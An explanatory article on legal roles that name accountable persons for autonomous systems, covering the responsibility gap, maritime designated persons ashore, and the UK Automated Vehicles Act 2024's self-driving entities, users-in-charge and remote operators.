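# Designated accountable persons for autonomous systems in law and regulation

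## What is a designated accountable person, and what problem is the role meant to solve?

A designated accountable person is a human or organisation that the law requires someone to name, before anything goes wrong, as answerable for a system or part of its operation. Lawmakers have created such roles for driverless vehicles in Britain, Germany and Japan, and for high-risk AI systems in the European Union. Merchant shipping and British finance have older versions, written for human organisations. The duties and the consequences of neglecting them vary greatly between roles.

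When a person drives through a red light, a police officer can write a ticket, and the violation goes on that person's licence. *Driverless Cars in California Immune From Traffic Tickets Under Current Laws* (McLaughlin, 2023) reported that driverless cars in the state had run red lights, blocked emergency vehicles and injured a pedestrian, but that police could write a traffic ticket only if someone was driving. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a citation had to go to a licensed person, and these cars had no such person in them. California chose the manufacturer to fill this gap. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice against the manufacturer, on the ground that it is the one able to correct how the car behaves.

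### The responsibility gap

A legislature can fairly easily fix an omission in a traffic code once it notices it. Philosophers have worried more about harms for which nobody seems to deserve the blame, however well the code is drafted. The usual name for this problem is the responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004).

Matthias ties responsibility to control: a person is responsible for an act only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had alternatives to choose from. This works well enough for ordinary machines. The manufacturer sets out in the manual what the device will do, and the operator who follows the manual takes on both control and responsibility. If the device departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which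 case its maker is. Occasionally nobody is to blame, as when a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, loses it in a hole through no fault of her own. Society then bears the cost.

If the Mars vehicle can learn, it stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses them to choose its route. If it then falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that led it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after landing. Matthias makes the same argument about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and about a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then injures a child.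 A machine that learns by trial and error while in service will make some errors, and its maker cannot promise to prevent them. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face harms for which no one can be held responsible because no one has enough control over the machine.

Two of Matthias's footnotes are important to what lawmakers did later. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of its dangers. The manufacturer would then be answering for an earlier decision that it did control, and a scheme that names a company in advance relies on a very similar kind of responsibility. The other footnote concerns a machine that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Matthias dismisses the idea of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take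 responsibility for it, because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Anyone who proposes a human overseer has to answer that objection.

Not everyone accepts that the gap is real or permanent. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts responses into three groups. Fatalists think nothing can close the gap, deflationists think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty, and a middle group offers constructive proposals. The deflationists seem to be right about compensation, since insurers routinely pay for accidents that are nobody's fault. Punishment is harder without a culprit, which is why the philosopher John Danaher, whose work the paper cites, wrote of a "retribution gap".

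### Many contributors

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when the machine does not learn, because dozens of people and several companies may have had a part in the system. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by acting on their own), which makes it hard to blame any one of them. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, lists nine jobs that should each have an owner, including data stewardship, approval for deployment, operation, incident response and redress for users. Without clear owners, the parties blame one another or "the algorithm".

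When many people contribute to a harm, one of them may well be at fault but hard to identify and prove responsible, whereas in Matthias's cases even a perfect investigation would find no one at fault. Naming a person in advance can spare victims the search in the first situation and give them someone who must answer for the harm in the second. But the justification is weaker in Matthias's cases, because the named person may have done nothing wrong.

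### Naming someone before the harm

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) justify the role by the duty it creates before any accident happens. The named person must guard against harm whether or not any occurs, as a surgeon must in the operating theatre. An inquiry after an accident asks who caused the harm, who foresaw it and who could have stopped it. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they hold that what a person must answer for afterwards depends on what her role obliged her to guard against.

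Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She did not see the message go out, and reading every message would have made the agent pointless. If responsibility required control over that one message, she would escape it, and probably so would everyone else. Baum and colleagues instead ask whether the rules she had set for the agent were adequate for her position, and whether she had inspected its work and revised the rules. They hold that she must answer for her conduct even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability.

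The role is a decent reply to Matthias because it bases responsibility on control in the weeks before a harm rather than at the moment it happens. It works only if the person actually had that control. Baum and colleagues distinguish between genuinely occupying a role and merely being assigned it by an employer, and they do not think that setting rules and keeping logs as a formality fulfils the duty. They conclude that a system nobody can oversee properly should not be deployed yet, which is close to the option Matthias thought unrealistic. A legislature can easily create a role, but whether anyone can fill it is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a bus on a fixed route and a general-purpose AI agent.

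### Five kinds of answerability

Owing people an explanation is also a long way from owing them money, or going to prison. When a minister or a company announces that somebody "will be responsible" for a machine, the phrase can mean any of five things:

- **Doing a task**, such as monitoring vehicles or auditing a ship's safety procedures.
- **Giving information**: keeping records, reporting accidents, replying to a regulator.
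- **Paying compensation** to whoever suffers the harm.
- **Facing regulatory penalties**, such as a fine or the loss of a permit.
- **Facing criminal charges**, which for a human can mean prison and for a company a conviction and a fine.

A law can impose any of these without the rest. A motor insurer owes a crash victim money but has no task in the car. When a shipowner hands a British ship over to a management company, one rule requires the owner only to report the company's name and details to the government. According to Straight Arrow News' *No driver, no ticket?*, California's notice to the manufacturer starts a review by the Department of Motor Vehicles, and a manufacturer that does not comply can lose its permit. The notice does not itself compensate anyone the car has hit.

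The law sometimes penalizes people for things they did not do themselves, as with parking fines. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* points out that when someone borrows a friend's car and parks it illegally, the registered owner pays. The same rule already applied to the operators of empty robotaxis, with no change in the law, at a time when the police could not ticket those cars for running a light. Few people object to paying a friend's parking fine, but more would object to a rule that sent the owner to prison for the friend's driving. The heavier the penalty, the more a scheme has to show that the named person could have prevented the harm.

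### Four questions, tried on a ship

Schemes differ in whether the law names a human or a company, and in what the named party must answer for. They also differ in what power that party has over the system and what it risks, personally or as a business.

Shipping has had a role of this kind, the "designated person ashore", since the 1990s. Sollien, Jensen and Schøyen (2014), in *Designated Person Ashore*, trace it to disasters such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987 and the fire on the *Scandinavian Star* in 1990, after which investigators blamed a poor safety culture in the companies' offices as well as on board. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its International Safety Management Code in 1993. According to AFCAN, a French association of ships' captains, the British delegation kept the designated person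 in the code's text.

Under the Code, each shipping company should name at least one person on land who can go straight to its top management, according to IIMS's *The role of a DPA White Paper* (2020). The company and the ship's master remain answerable alongside that person.

The UK Government's draft *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* set out the duties most clearly, with separate ones for the company, the master and the designated person. The company must comply with the Code and take all reasonable steps to see that the crew operates the ship under its safety management system, the documented procedures for running it safely. The master must operate the ship in line with that system. The designated person must monitor safety and pollution prevention, take the steps necessary to ensure compliance, and ensure proper provision for the ship's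 crew, equipment and maintenance.

That last duty is hard for an employee to fulfil because someone else controls the money for crew and maintenance. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Designated persons* says that the holder should be able to secure adequate resources, and direct access to management is supposed to make this possible. Sollien and colleagues found that this access is weaker than it sounds. The Code does not define top management, and in one company they examined, the designated person reported to a safety director and could contact the managing director when needed. If the managing director did not want to hear about a defect, the Code gave the designated person no right to go to the board, and an employee would probably be reluctant to do so anyway.

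The risk to the designated person is the least certain of the four. The UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014*, which the 2026 rules replaced, made certain breaches offences by the company. Sollien and colleagues interviewed four designated persons and two other specialists. They describe a worry about personal prosecution, particularly after oil spills, and they expected trial outcomes to vary between countries. They observed that owners had been charged before, but that charging someone with far less authority was new. In the British accident reports they reviewed, however, investigators had examined the companies' safety systems without specifically mentioning the designated person. Four interviews cannot establish how the whole industry sees the role, but they do show that designated persons can fear a liability whose extent nobody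 has made clear to them.

### Levels of driving automation

How much power a person has over a road vehicle depends first on how much of the driving the machine does. Engineers and many lawmakers describe this with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry.

| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
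| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and correct errors at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and can reach a safe stop by itself | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

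Two steps matter most for accountability. From Level 2 to Level 3, the human stops being the driver and becomes a fallback, who may look away but must respond to a request to take over. From Level 3 to Level 4, a human fallback is no longer needed, because the vehicle can handle its own failures, for example by pulling over. Anyone still involved in a Level 4 journey may be in a control room miles away, with authority over a dozen vehicles. The levels apply to the feature in use, so one car can offer Level 2 in a city and Level 3 on a motorway. They are engineering terms, and each country's law decides separately who is accountable at each level.

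### What success would look like

The simplest test of a scheme is whether people can tell who is accountable. A police officer at the roadside or a pedestrian in hospital should be able to find the name without hiring an investigator. A well-drafted law can pass this test on the day it takes effect. Other tests depend on evidence from accidents, claims and inspections, so a scheme covering only a few vehicles may look excellent for years before there is much evidence that it works.

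Victims should be paid promptly, without having to show which of many contributors made the mistake. Authorities should get the information they need, even when it embarrasses the people who supply it. Punishment can conflict with this need for information. The designated person's audit reports are open to outside auditors, and after an accident they may also reach investigators and claimants. Someone who could face charges based on his own reports has a reason to soften them. Sollien and colleagues discuss the temptation for a company to downgrade a serious defect so that its ship can leave port.

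Better conduct is the hardest result to demonstrate, because a fall in accidents that looks like the work of a conscientious supervisor may come from better equipment or a change of route. The *PIR of the Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2014* (2021), by Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, recommended keeping the regulations, but that recommendation covered the whole set of rules and does not show what the designated person contributed.

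Last, blame should fall on those with control. A scheme could do well on every other criterion and still fail this one if the designated person is a junior employee who monitors vehicles on a screen while someone more senior decides how many vehicles that employee must monitor.

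## Who answers in Britain when a car drives itself with someone at the wheel?

When a car drives itself in Britain, a company answers for the driving, because the person at the wheel has little influence on it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself to have such a company, called an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE). While the car drives itself, the person at the wheel is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. She loses this protection if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so in time.

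The scheme comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. According to the government's policy notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the commissions consulted three times between November 2018 and December 2020, held more than 350 meetings and analysed more than 400 written responses. Their joint report then made 75 recommendations, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022). It proposed three new legal roles, which were the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), the user-in-charge, and a licensed operator for journeys on which no one aboard has to be ready to drive. The Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* states that whoever sits in the driving seat would no longer answer for the car's driving, and that the company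 that obtained the authorisation would face regulatory sanctions if anything went wrong.

Most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. Ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles.

### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it was designed or adapted so that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. It travels safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard", and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers must frame the safety principles so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent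 human drivers, which is presumably a higher standard than the average motorist meets.

The monitoring condition rules out many cars now on sale. A Level 2 car fails the test however well it steers, because its driver has to watch the road.

Ministers apply the test to a feature in particular places and conditions. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the government's notes on each section, gives the example of a vehicle that can drive itself only on a motorway in daylight. The same car might have a separate feature for car parks. For each feature, the authorisation must specify where and when it works, how it turns on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. After a crash, these details determine which feature, if any, was on, and therefore who is liable.

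### What the company must show

The transport secretary must make rules to ensure that every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. The company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to meet its obligations. The Act leaves the definition of good repute and the minimum sum of money to regulations.

The ASDE has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard of the self-driving test for as long as the authorisation lasts. If Parliament changed a traffic rule, for example, the regulations could require the ASDE to make sure that its cars followed the new one. The ASDE can test and correct the software in all its cars, though it cannot steer an individual car away from danger. Baum and colleagues look for an accountable person who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, and the ASDE comes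 much closer to meeting that criterion than the user in the driving seat.

A public register must name the ASDE for each authorisation, and no authorisation takes effect until it is on the register. A victim can therefore look up the company, but she would need data from the car to find out whether it was driving itself when it hit her.

### The user's immunity and its limits

A user-in-charge is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised feature is on. Section 47 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives. *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (McCormick, 2022) lists dangerous driving, careless driving, speeding and running a red light among the offences that the commissions wanted the immunity to cover.

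The immunity can also continue after she takes the wheel. Suppose the car pulls out in front of a lorry and hands back control just before the impact. She commits no offence if the car's move caused the crash and she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. Addleshaw Goddard's *summary of law commission recommendations* describes the same exception for infractions immediately after a handover.

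For other purposes the user is still the driver. She must stay awake, in the driving seat and off her phone. She is also responsible for insurance, securing any load and children's seatbelts. The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so she cannot have the car drive her home while she is drunk. It also does not cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking once she has chosen to leave the car. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment to make the feature work where the government has not authorised it.

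The Act adds an offence of using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state. A user commits it if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when she turned the feature on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's condition causes a death. If she moves to the back seat while the car is driving itself, the law still treats her as the driver. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* gives moving to another seat as an example of a new offence, using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

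Someone who relies on the immunity in court has to prove that she was a user-in-charge at the time and that no deadline for taking over had passed. This could be difficult, because the best evidence is in the car's data, which the ASDE will probably hold. The government can make ASDEs share data with others, but the Act's examples of recipients are public authorities and businesses such as insurers, and do not include a motorist accused of a crime.

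### Transition demands

A transition demand is a signal from the car that the user must take control by the end of a set period, called the transition period. The car might issue one as it nears the end of a motorway, if the government has authorised its self-driving feature only for motorways.

The Act requires ministers to make rules about these demands and to secure the following results as far as is reasonably practicable. Anyone who could legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, must be able to perceive the demand. The user must have enough time to get ready and take over, and the car must keep driving safely and legally until that time ends. The car must then give another alert and, if the user still does nothing, deal with the situation safely.

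The Act does not set a number of seconds or define what dealing with the situation safely involves. A car might pull over or stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, which is not very safe on a busy motorway. Either way, the car must do more than Level 3 requires, which brings it close to Level 4.

A police officer can also trigger a transition demand by signalling a self-driving car to stop. The car does not commit an infraction as long as it issues the demand immediately and passes the order on to the user by the end of the transition period. The order then binds the user as if the officer had given it to her.

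When the period ends, the user loses her immunity for whatever happens next, even if she has not touched the wheel. Prosecutors still have to find an ordinary driving offence to charge, because the Act does not make failure to respond an offence in its own right. Addleshaw Goddard's summary wrongly described it as one.

### What the company risks on the road

An authorised vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. The Act treats this hypothetical person's state of mind as impossible to prove, so speeding counts as an infraction but an offence that depends on intent does not.

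The government can issue the ASDE a compliance notice for the infraction, but the company does not get a criminal record. The notice requires the company to make similar infractions less likely, perhaps by changing the software. The government can also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. If the redress notice orders a payment, the person owed the money can recover it as a debt. The government can fine the company too, and add a daily sum if a breach of the rules continues. The Act leaves the maximum fine to regulations, which may tie it to the company's turnover.

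Losing the authorisation would probably do the company more harm. The government can lawfully vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation after a single infraction, and one authorisation can cover every car of a particular type. Ministers normally have to give the company notice and consider its reply, but in an urgent case they can suspend the authorisation first and consider the company's reply afterwards. They can also suspend it on suspicion alone while they investigate. The company may appeal to a tribunal. According to the *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the government expects to make most changes with the company's agreement.

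After a suspension, owners can still drive their cars themselves but can't use the self-driving feature. The company may therefore have to explain to thousands of customers why something they paid for has stopped working.

### Lying to the regulator

The government relies largely on what the ASDE tells it when deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. The commissions concluded that existing law on corporate manslaughter, fraud, and health and safety left gaps here, and recommended new offences. These are the only criminal offences in the scheme designed for the ASDE and the people who run it.

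A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information that bears on safety, or fails to supply such information when the rules require it. Information bears on safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The offences apply as soon as a company seeks to become an ASDE. Anyone who destroys or alters the information to keep it from the government also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, though a company would face an unlimited fine instead. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Failing to comply with a formal demand for information or an interview carries up to two years in prison.

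If someone dies or suffers serious injury, the maximum sentence can rise to 14 years. For example, a company's tests might show that its cars often miss motorcyclists at dusk, and the company might leave this out of its application. If one of its cars then kills a motorcyclist at dusk, the aggravated offence applies because the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of that kind of incident. It would not apply if the car had killed a pedestrian at noon for an unrelated reason.

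#### The nominated individual

The Act lets ministers require each ASDE to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it supplies. The policy notes describe this nomination as compulsory, but the Act itself does not require it. The individual must consent, and the rules must state when the nomination ends, so that someone who leaves the company is not responsible for what it does afterwards.

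If the company commits one of the information offences, the nominated individual commits it too. She has a defence if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the company's offence. She cannot rely on the company's own diligence, because under section 26 the company's due diligence defence is disregarded when deciding whether it committed an offence for which she can be liable.

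The law is more lenient towards senior managers than towards the nominated individual. A senior manager is guilty only if the prosecution proves that he consented to the company's offence or connived in it. An engineer who serves as the nominated individual could therefore face charges over a misleading safety file, while the executive who understaffed her department would not, unless someone could show that he knew what was going on.

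The Act makes the nominated individual liable without giving her any powers. Shipping's designated person ashore at least has direct access to the highest level of management, though that access can be weak. Nothing in the Act entitles the nominated individual to see test data, refuse to submit a file or go to the board. Ministers could still add such rights in regulations, and a sensible candidate would insist on them before consenting. Section 26 covers the basic information offences but does not mention the aggravated 14-year offence, so a court might have to decide whether she could be guilty of that as well.

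Penalties like these could make people reluctant to talk after an accident. The Act partly addresses this. If a person answers a formal demand, prosecutors can't use the answers against them, except in cases about false or withheld information and similar dishonesty. The Act also creates separate inspectors, who investigate incidents to learn from them and do not assign blame.

### Who pays the victim

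Fines go to the government, and a different statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, deals with compensation for victims. If an insured automated vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to show that the user, the ASDE or a programmer was negligent. For uninsured vehicles belonging to certain public bodies, the owner pays instead.

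Parliament passed this Act six years before the ASDE existed, and the relevant sections have been in force since April 2021. They originally applied to vehicles on a government list. The 2024 Act applies them to authorised vehicles instead, and treats a vehicle as driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised feature switched on.

The user can also claim for her own injuries, which she could not do if she had crashed an ordinary car. She gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. The insurer may also refuse her claim if she made software changes that the policy forbids, or failed to install an update that she should have known was critical to safety. In those cases the insurer still pays an outsider hit by the car, and can try to recover the money from the insured person at fault. The insurer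 does not cover damage to the automated vehicle itself, and it pays less to a victim who was partly to blame.

After settling with the victim, the insurer can claim against anyone else legally liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. The dispute about fault is then between companies, and the victim does not have to wait for the result.

### An ignored demand, second by second

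Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 60 miles an hour when it detects roadworks that its authorisation does not cover. The transition period is ten seconds, a figure made up for this example.

At second 0 the car sounds an alarm. The woman at the wheel is absorbed in a novel and does not react. At second 5 she is still reading and still immune, because the car has to drive safely and legally until the period ends. At second 10 the car gives its final alert and her immunity expires. In this example, the authorisation requires the car to slow down and stop with its hazard lights on. At second 14 the car collides with a motorcyclist, who breaks his leg.

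| What happened | The user | The ASDE | The motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collision came early, at second 5 | Immune | Faces regulatory action if the car committed an infraction | The insurer pays |
| The car was stopping at second 14 as its authorisation required | May face prosecution as the driver | Faces regulatory action only if the stop was itself an infraction | The insurer pays if the feature was still on |
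| The car ignored the missed handover and continued at 60 | Immune again | Faces regulatory action for breaking the authorisation rules and for any infraction | The insurer pays if the feature was still on |

If the car was stopping as required, the most likely charge against the user is careless driving. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* describes her as responsible for the outcome of not taking back control when properly requested. But the Act does not attribute the car's movements to her if she did not cause them, so the prosecution would have to show that her own conduct, sitting with a book through two alarms, amounted to the offence. Courts can have little guidance yet on how to judge a driver for failing to act while a machine was driving.

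Her position is much better if the car continued at full speed, because section 48(2) restores her immunity when the collision results from the car's failure to deal safely with a missed handover. She needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. She faces a much heavier burden if she wants to show that the alarm never sounded.

The insurer is automatically liable to the motorcyclist only if the car was driving itself, which depends on when the authorisation treats the feature as off. If it is off from second 10, the collision at second 14 is not enough by itself for a claim under the 2018 Act. He would have to argue that the user was negligent, or that something the car did before second 10 helped to cause the accident. The user's motor insurance would probably still pay, but the motorcyclist would have lost the main benefit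 of the 2018 Act, which is that he need not prove fault. Ministers can avoid this by making sure that the feature counts as on until the car has stopped or someone has taken over.

### If the company disappears

Cars often outlast the companies that write their software. If an ASDE no longer exists or can no longer receive a notice, Schedule 1 lets the government suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice, without the company's agreement or the usual warning.

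Owners can still drive the car themselves. A person who turns on the feature after the government has published notice of the change would normally have no immunity, but the Act protects her if she could not reasonably have known about it. Ministers must also make rules that reduce the chance of such mistakes. The *Commentary on provisions of Act* suggests switching the feature off remotely. That works well if the company has lost its authorisation but still has engineers. It is not obvious who would send the signal if the company had closed and its servers were off.

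A crash victim is better off if the government has suspended a vehicle's authorisation than if it has withdrawn it. A suspended vehicle loses its authorised status only for certain purposes, and its insurer remains automatically liable. After a withdrawal, the vehicle is no longer an authorised automated vehicle, and on a plain reading the insurer's automatic liability ends. Someone hit by a car that continued to drive itself would then have to prove fault. The government would therefore do better to suspend the authorisation first, and withdraw it only once it is confident that the feature is off in every car.

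The Act holds a former ASDE responsible for what happened while it held the role, and the government can still demand information from it or fine it. These powers are useful when a company has left the business but nearly useless when it has no staff or money. The requirement of good financial standing is meant to reduce that risk. The Act does not appoint a successor or set aside money to maintain the software, so the car's owner bears the loss of the feature.

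### Can a company stand in for a driver?

A driver who kills someone can go to prison, but if an authorised car drives in exactly the same way, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) faces notices, a fine and perhaps a suspension. The victim's family may reasonably feel that the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats the death as an administrative matter.

The Act's defenders can reply that a compliance notice can change how every car of a given type behaves, whereas jailing a driver takes only one bad driver off the road. The threat of suspension should also worry a company that has sold thousands of those cars. People inside the company can still go to prison if they hide a danger from the government.

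This is a reasonable deterrent if ministers set a high maximum fine and are willing to switch off a popular feature. It does less to satisfy the family's wish to see somebody punished. The new prison sentences are for dishonesty about safety and for obstructing the government. A company that described its system honestly, won authorisation and then turned out to be wrong would commit none of the information offences, however many people its cars had hurt. Other criminal law still applies, but the commissions had already found gaps in it. The retribution gap that Danaher described therefore remains for honest mistakes. I think Parliament was right to accept that gap, because punishing a person for a mistake she neither made nor concealed would only satisfy the demand for a culprit.

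### Blame for an impossible takeover

The other worry is about the user's readiness to drive. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that someone who has not been driving is less aware of the road and less able to take back control safely. A person absorbed in a novel may need several seconds to work out which lane she is in. If the transition period is too short, the Act would make her a driver again before she is fit to drive.

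Parliament anticipated much of this. The user loses her immunity only if the car issued the demand under the government's rules, and those rules must be designed to give her enough time to respond. If she takes over and crashes because of something the car did earlier, the court must compare her with a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Those words should allow the court to consider that she had been looking at the road for only two seconds.

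The user's protection still depends on how long the rules give her to take over. Ministers have to choose a period that suits a tired 70-year-old at night as well as an alert 30-year-old at noon, but only as far as is reasonably practicable. If the period is too short, a car could comply with every rule while its user had no realistic chance of taking over. She would lose the immunity and have to rely on the court accepting that her failure was not careless driving. A more cautious law would have let her keep the immunity whenever a careful and competent person in her position could not have taken over in time. The Act already applies that standard to a user who takes the wheel and crashes, and it is hard to see why someone who never managed to take it should get less protection.

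## Who answers in Britain when no one in the vehicle is in charge?

Once the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, two companies will be responsible for a British journey on which no one aboard has to be ready to drive. The authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) will be responsible for how the vehicle drives, as it is when someone is at the wheel. A second company, the no-user-in-charge operator, will be responsible for noticing and dealing with problems during the journey. No company holds either role yet, because the government does not expect to bring the relevant parts of the Act into force until late 2027. The robotaxis that began carrying paying passengers in London in September 2026 have a licensed driver in the front seat, who is legally responsible for the car.

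### What the operator oversees

Sections 12 and 13 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allow the transport secretary to license operators, but leave most of the operators' duties to regulations. If ministers make those regulations, they must aim to give the operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during a journey. The operator must also meet the same conditions of repute, finances and competence as the ASDE.

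The Act describes these journeys as "overseen", which means that the regulations place requirements on an operator in respect of them. The word suggests that somebody is watching the car, but unless the regulations demand more, an operator could oversee a thousand journeys with very few people looking at screens.

A journey falls under the scheme if the vehicle has an authorised no-user-in-charge feature and, at any point, either the feature is on or nobody inside is controlling the vehicle. If a woman drives her own car to the motorway, turns on such a feature and goes to sleep in the back, the whole trip counts, including the part she drove.

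The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, describes the operator's work in more detail. The operator might track each vehicle's location, planned journey, passengers and load. It would have to handle maintenance, breakdowns, passengers in difficulty, and emergencies that require someone to speak to the police. It might also need to send out a support vehicle or advise the self-driving system from a control room.

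Responsibility for insurance would depend on who owns the vehicle and on the conditions of the operator's licence. The Department for Transport expects the operator of a fleet to arrange insurance. The owner of a private car might remain responsible for insurance and roadworthiness, while the operator handled breakdowns. The owner would presumably have to pay an operator, because the Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

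### Dividing the work with the ASDE

The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the operator non-driving tasks, such as keeping vehicles roadworthy and responding to breakdowns. This makes many problems easy to assign, but a few involve both companies.

| Problem | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light | The ASDE |
| A fleet car sets off with a bald tyre | The operator |
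| A passenger collapses | The operator |
| The car stops at roadworks and blocks a junction | The operator for clearing the junction, and the ASDE if the car should have coped |
| A remote employee steers the car into a parked van | The operator, and perhaps the employee as the driver |

The Department for Transport distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A remote assistant might identify an object in the road or suggest a path around it. The department believes this work should not be safety-critical, and that the self-driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives.

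That principle could be hard to apply after an accident. An assistant might tell a stationary car that the object ahead is an empty cardboard box when the box is full of tools, and the car might then drive into it. The ASDE answers for the driving, but the operator's employee gave the bad advice. The ASDE could say that the advice was wrong, and the operator could say that the car should have checked it. The regulations will need to settle how far a car may rely on an assistant's advice.

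A remote driver steers and brakes from a control room. The department suggests operators might use remote driving at low speed to move a faulty car to the roadside, or to get a car past something it cannot handle even with advice. A freight company might also use it routinely: a remote driver would take a lorry from the depot to the motorway, and the lorry would drive itself from there.

An accident victim could be in a weaker legal position if the vehicle had a remote driver. The insurer's automatic liability under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 apparently does not cover a vehicle that someone is steering from a control room, so a pedestrian hit by one might have to prove that the remote driver was negligent. The department recognises that insurance policies may need to cover remote intervention, but extending them would not by itself remove the need to prove fault.

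The operator may contract out maintenance, data management or even the control room, but it would keep ultimate legal responsibility for overseeing journeys, so victims and regulators should not have to pursue a subcontractor. It also means Britain, unlike Germany, does not plan to name an individual supervisor for the vehicle. The department asked how many vehicles one assistant should support at once, and what hours and training assistants should have, but proposed no figures. The answers will largely determine whether the operator can notice a problem in time to act.

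### One company in both roles

A robotaxi company that writes its own software and runs its own fleet could be both the ASDE and the operator. The Department for Transport expects some companies to take on both roles and has promised an "integrated scheme" for them.

This would have advantages. In the cardboard box example, the regulator would deal with only one company, which would hold both the car's data and the control room's records. Its engineers would also hear about faults directly from the people who deal with stranded cars.

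If one company were both the ASDE and the operator, the main loss would be an independent critic. A separate operator whose cars kept stopping at junctions would have a commercial reason to complain to the ASDE and, if that failed, to the regulator. A company in both roles could decide privately that having staff rescue the cars is cheaper than fixing the software. If it went bankrupt, its vehicles could also lose both their software company and their control room.

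The government could reduce the first problem by letting companies combine their applications but not their records. If a company had to report how often its control room intervened and why, the regulator could see when staff were making up for poor software. Forcing every robotaxi company to hire an outside operator seems excessive, particularly as the operator would depend on the company for its business.

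### How much of the Act is in force

The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* sets a target of 2027 for putting the whole Act into effect, and by March 2026 the expected date had narrowed to late 2027. The call for evidence on operators and much of the rest of the scheme ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026. As of 11 June 2026, the Department for Transport had not published a response on the call's web page.

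Part 5 of the Act, on permits for automated passenger services, came into force early, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. A permit exempts a driverless service from the laws on taxis, private hire vehicles (minicabs) and buses, which were written for vehicles with drivers. It does not make its holder an ASDE or a licensed no-user-in-charge operator, though the government could later require operators to have one.

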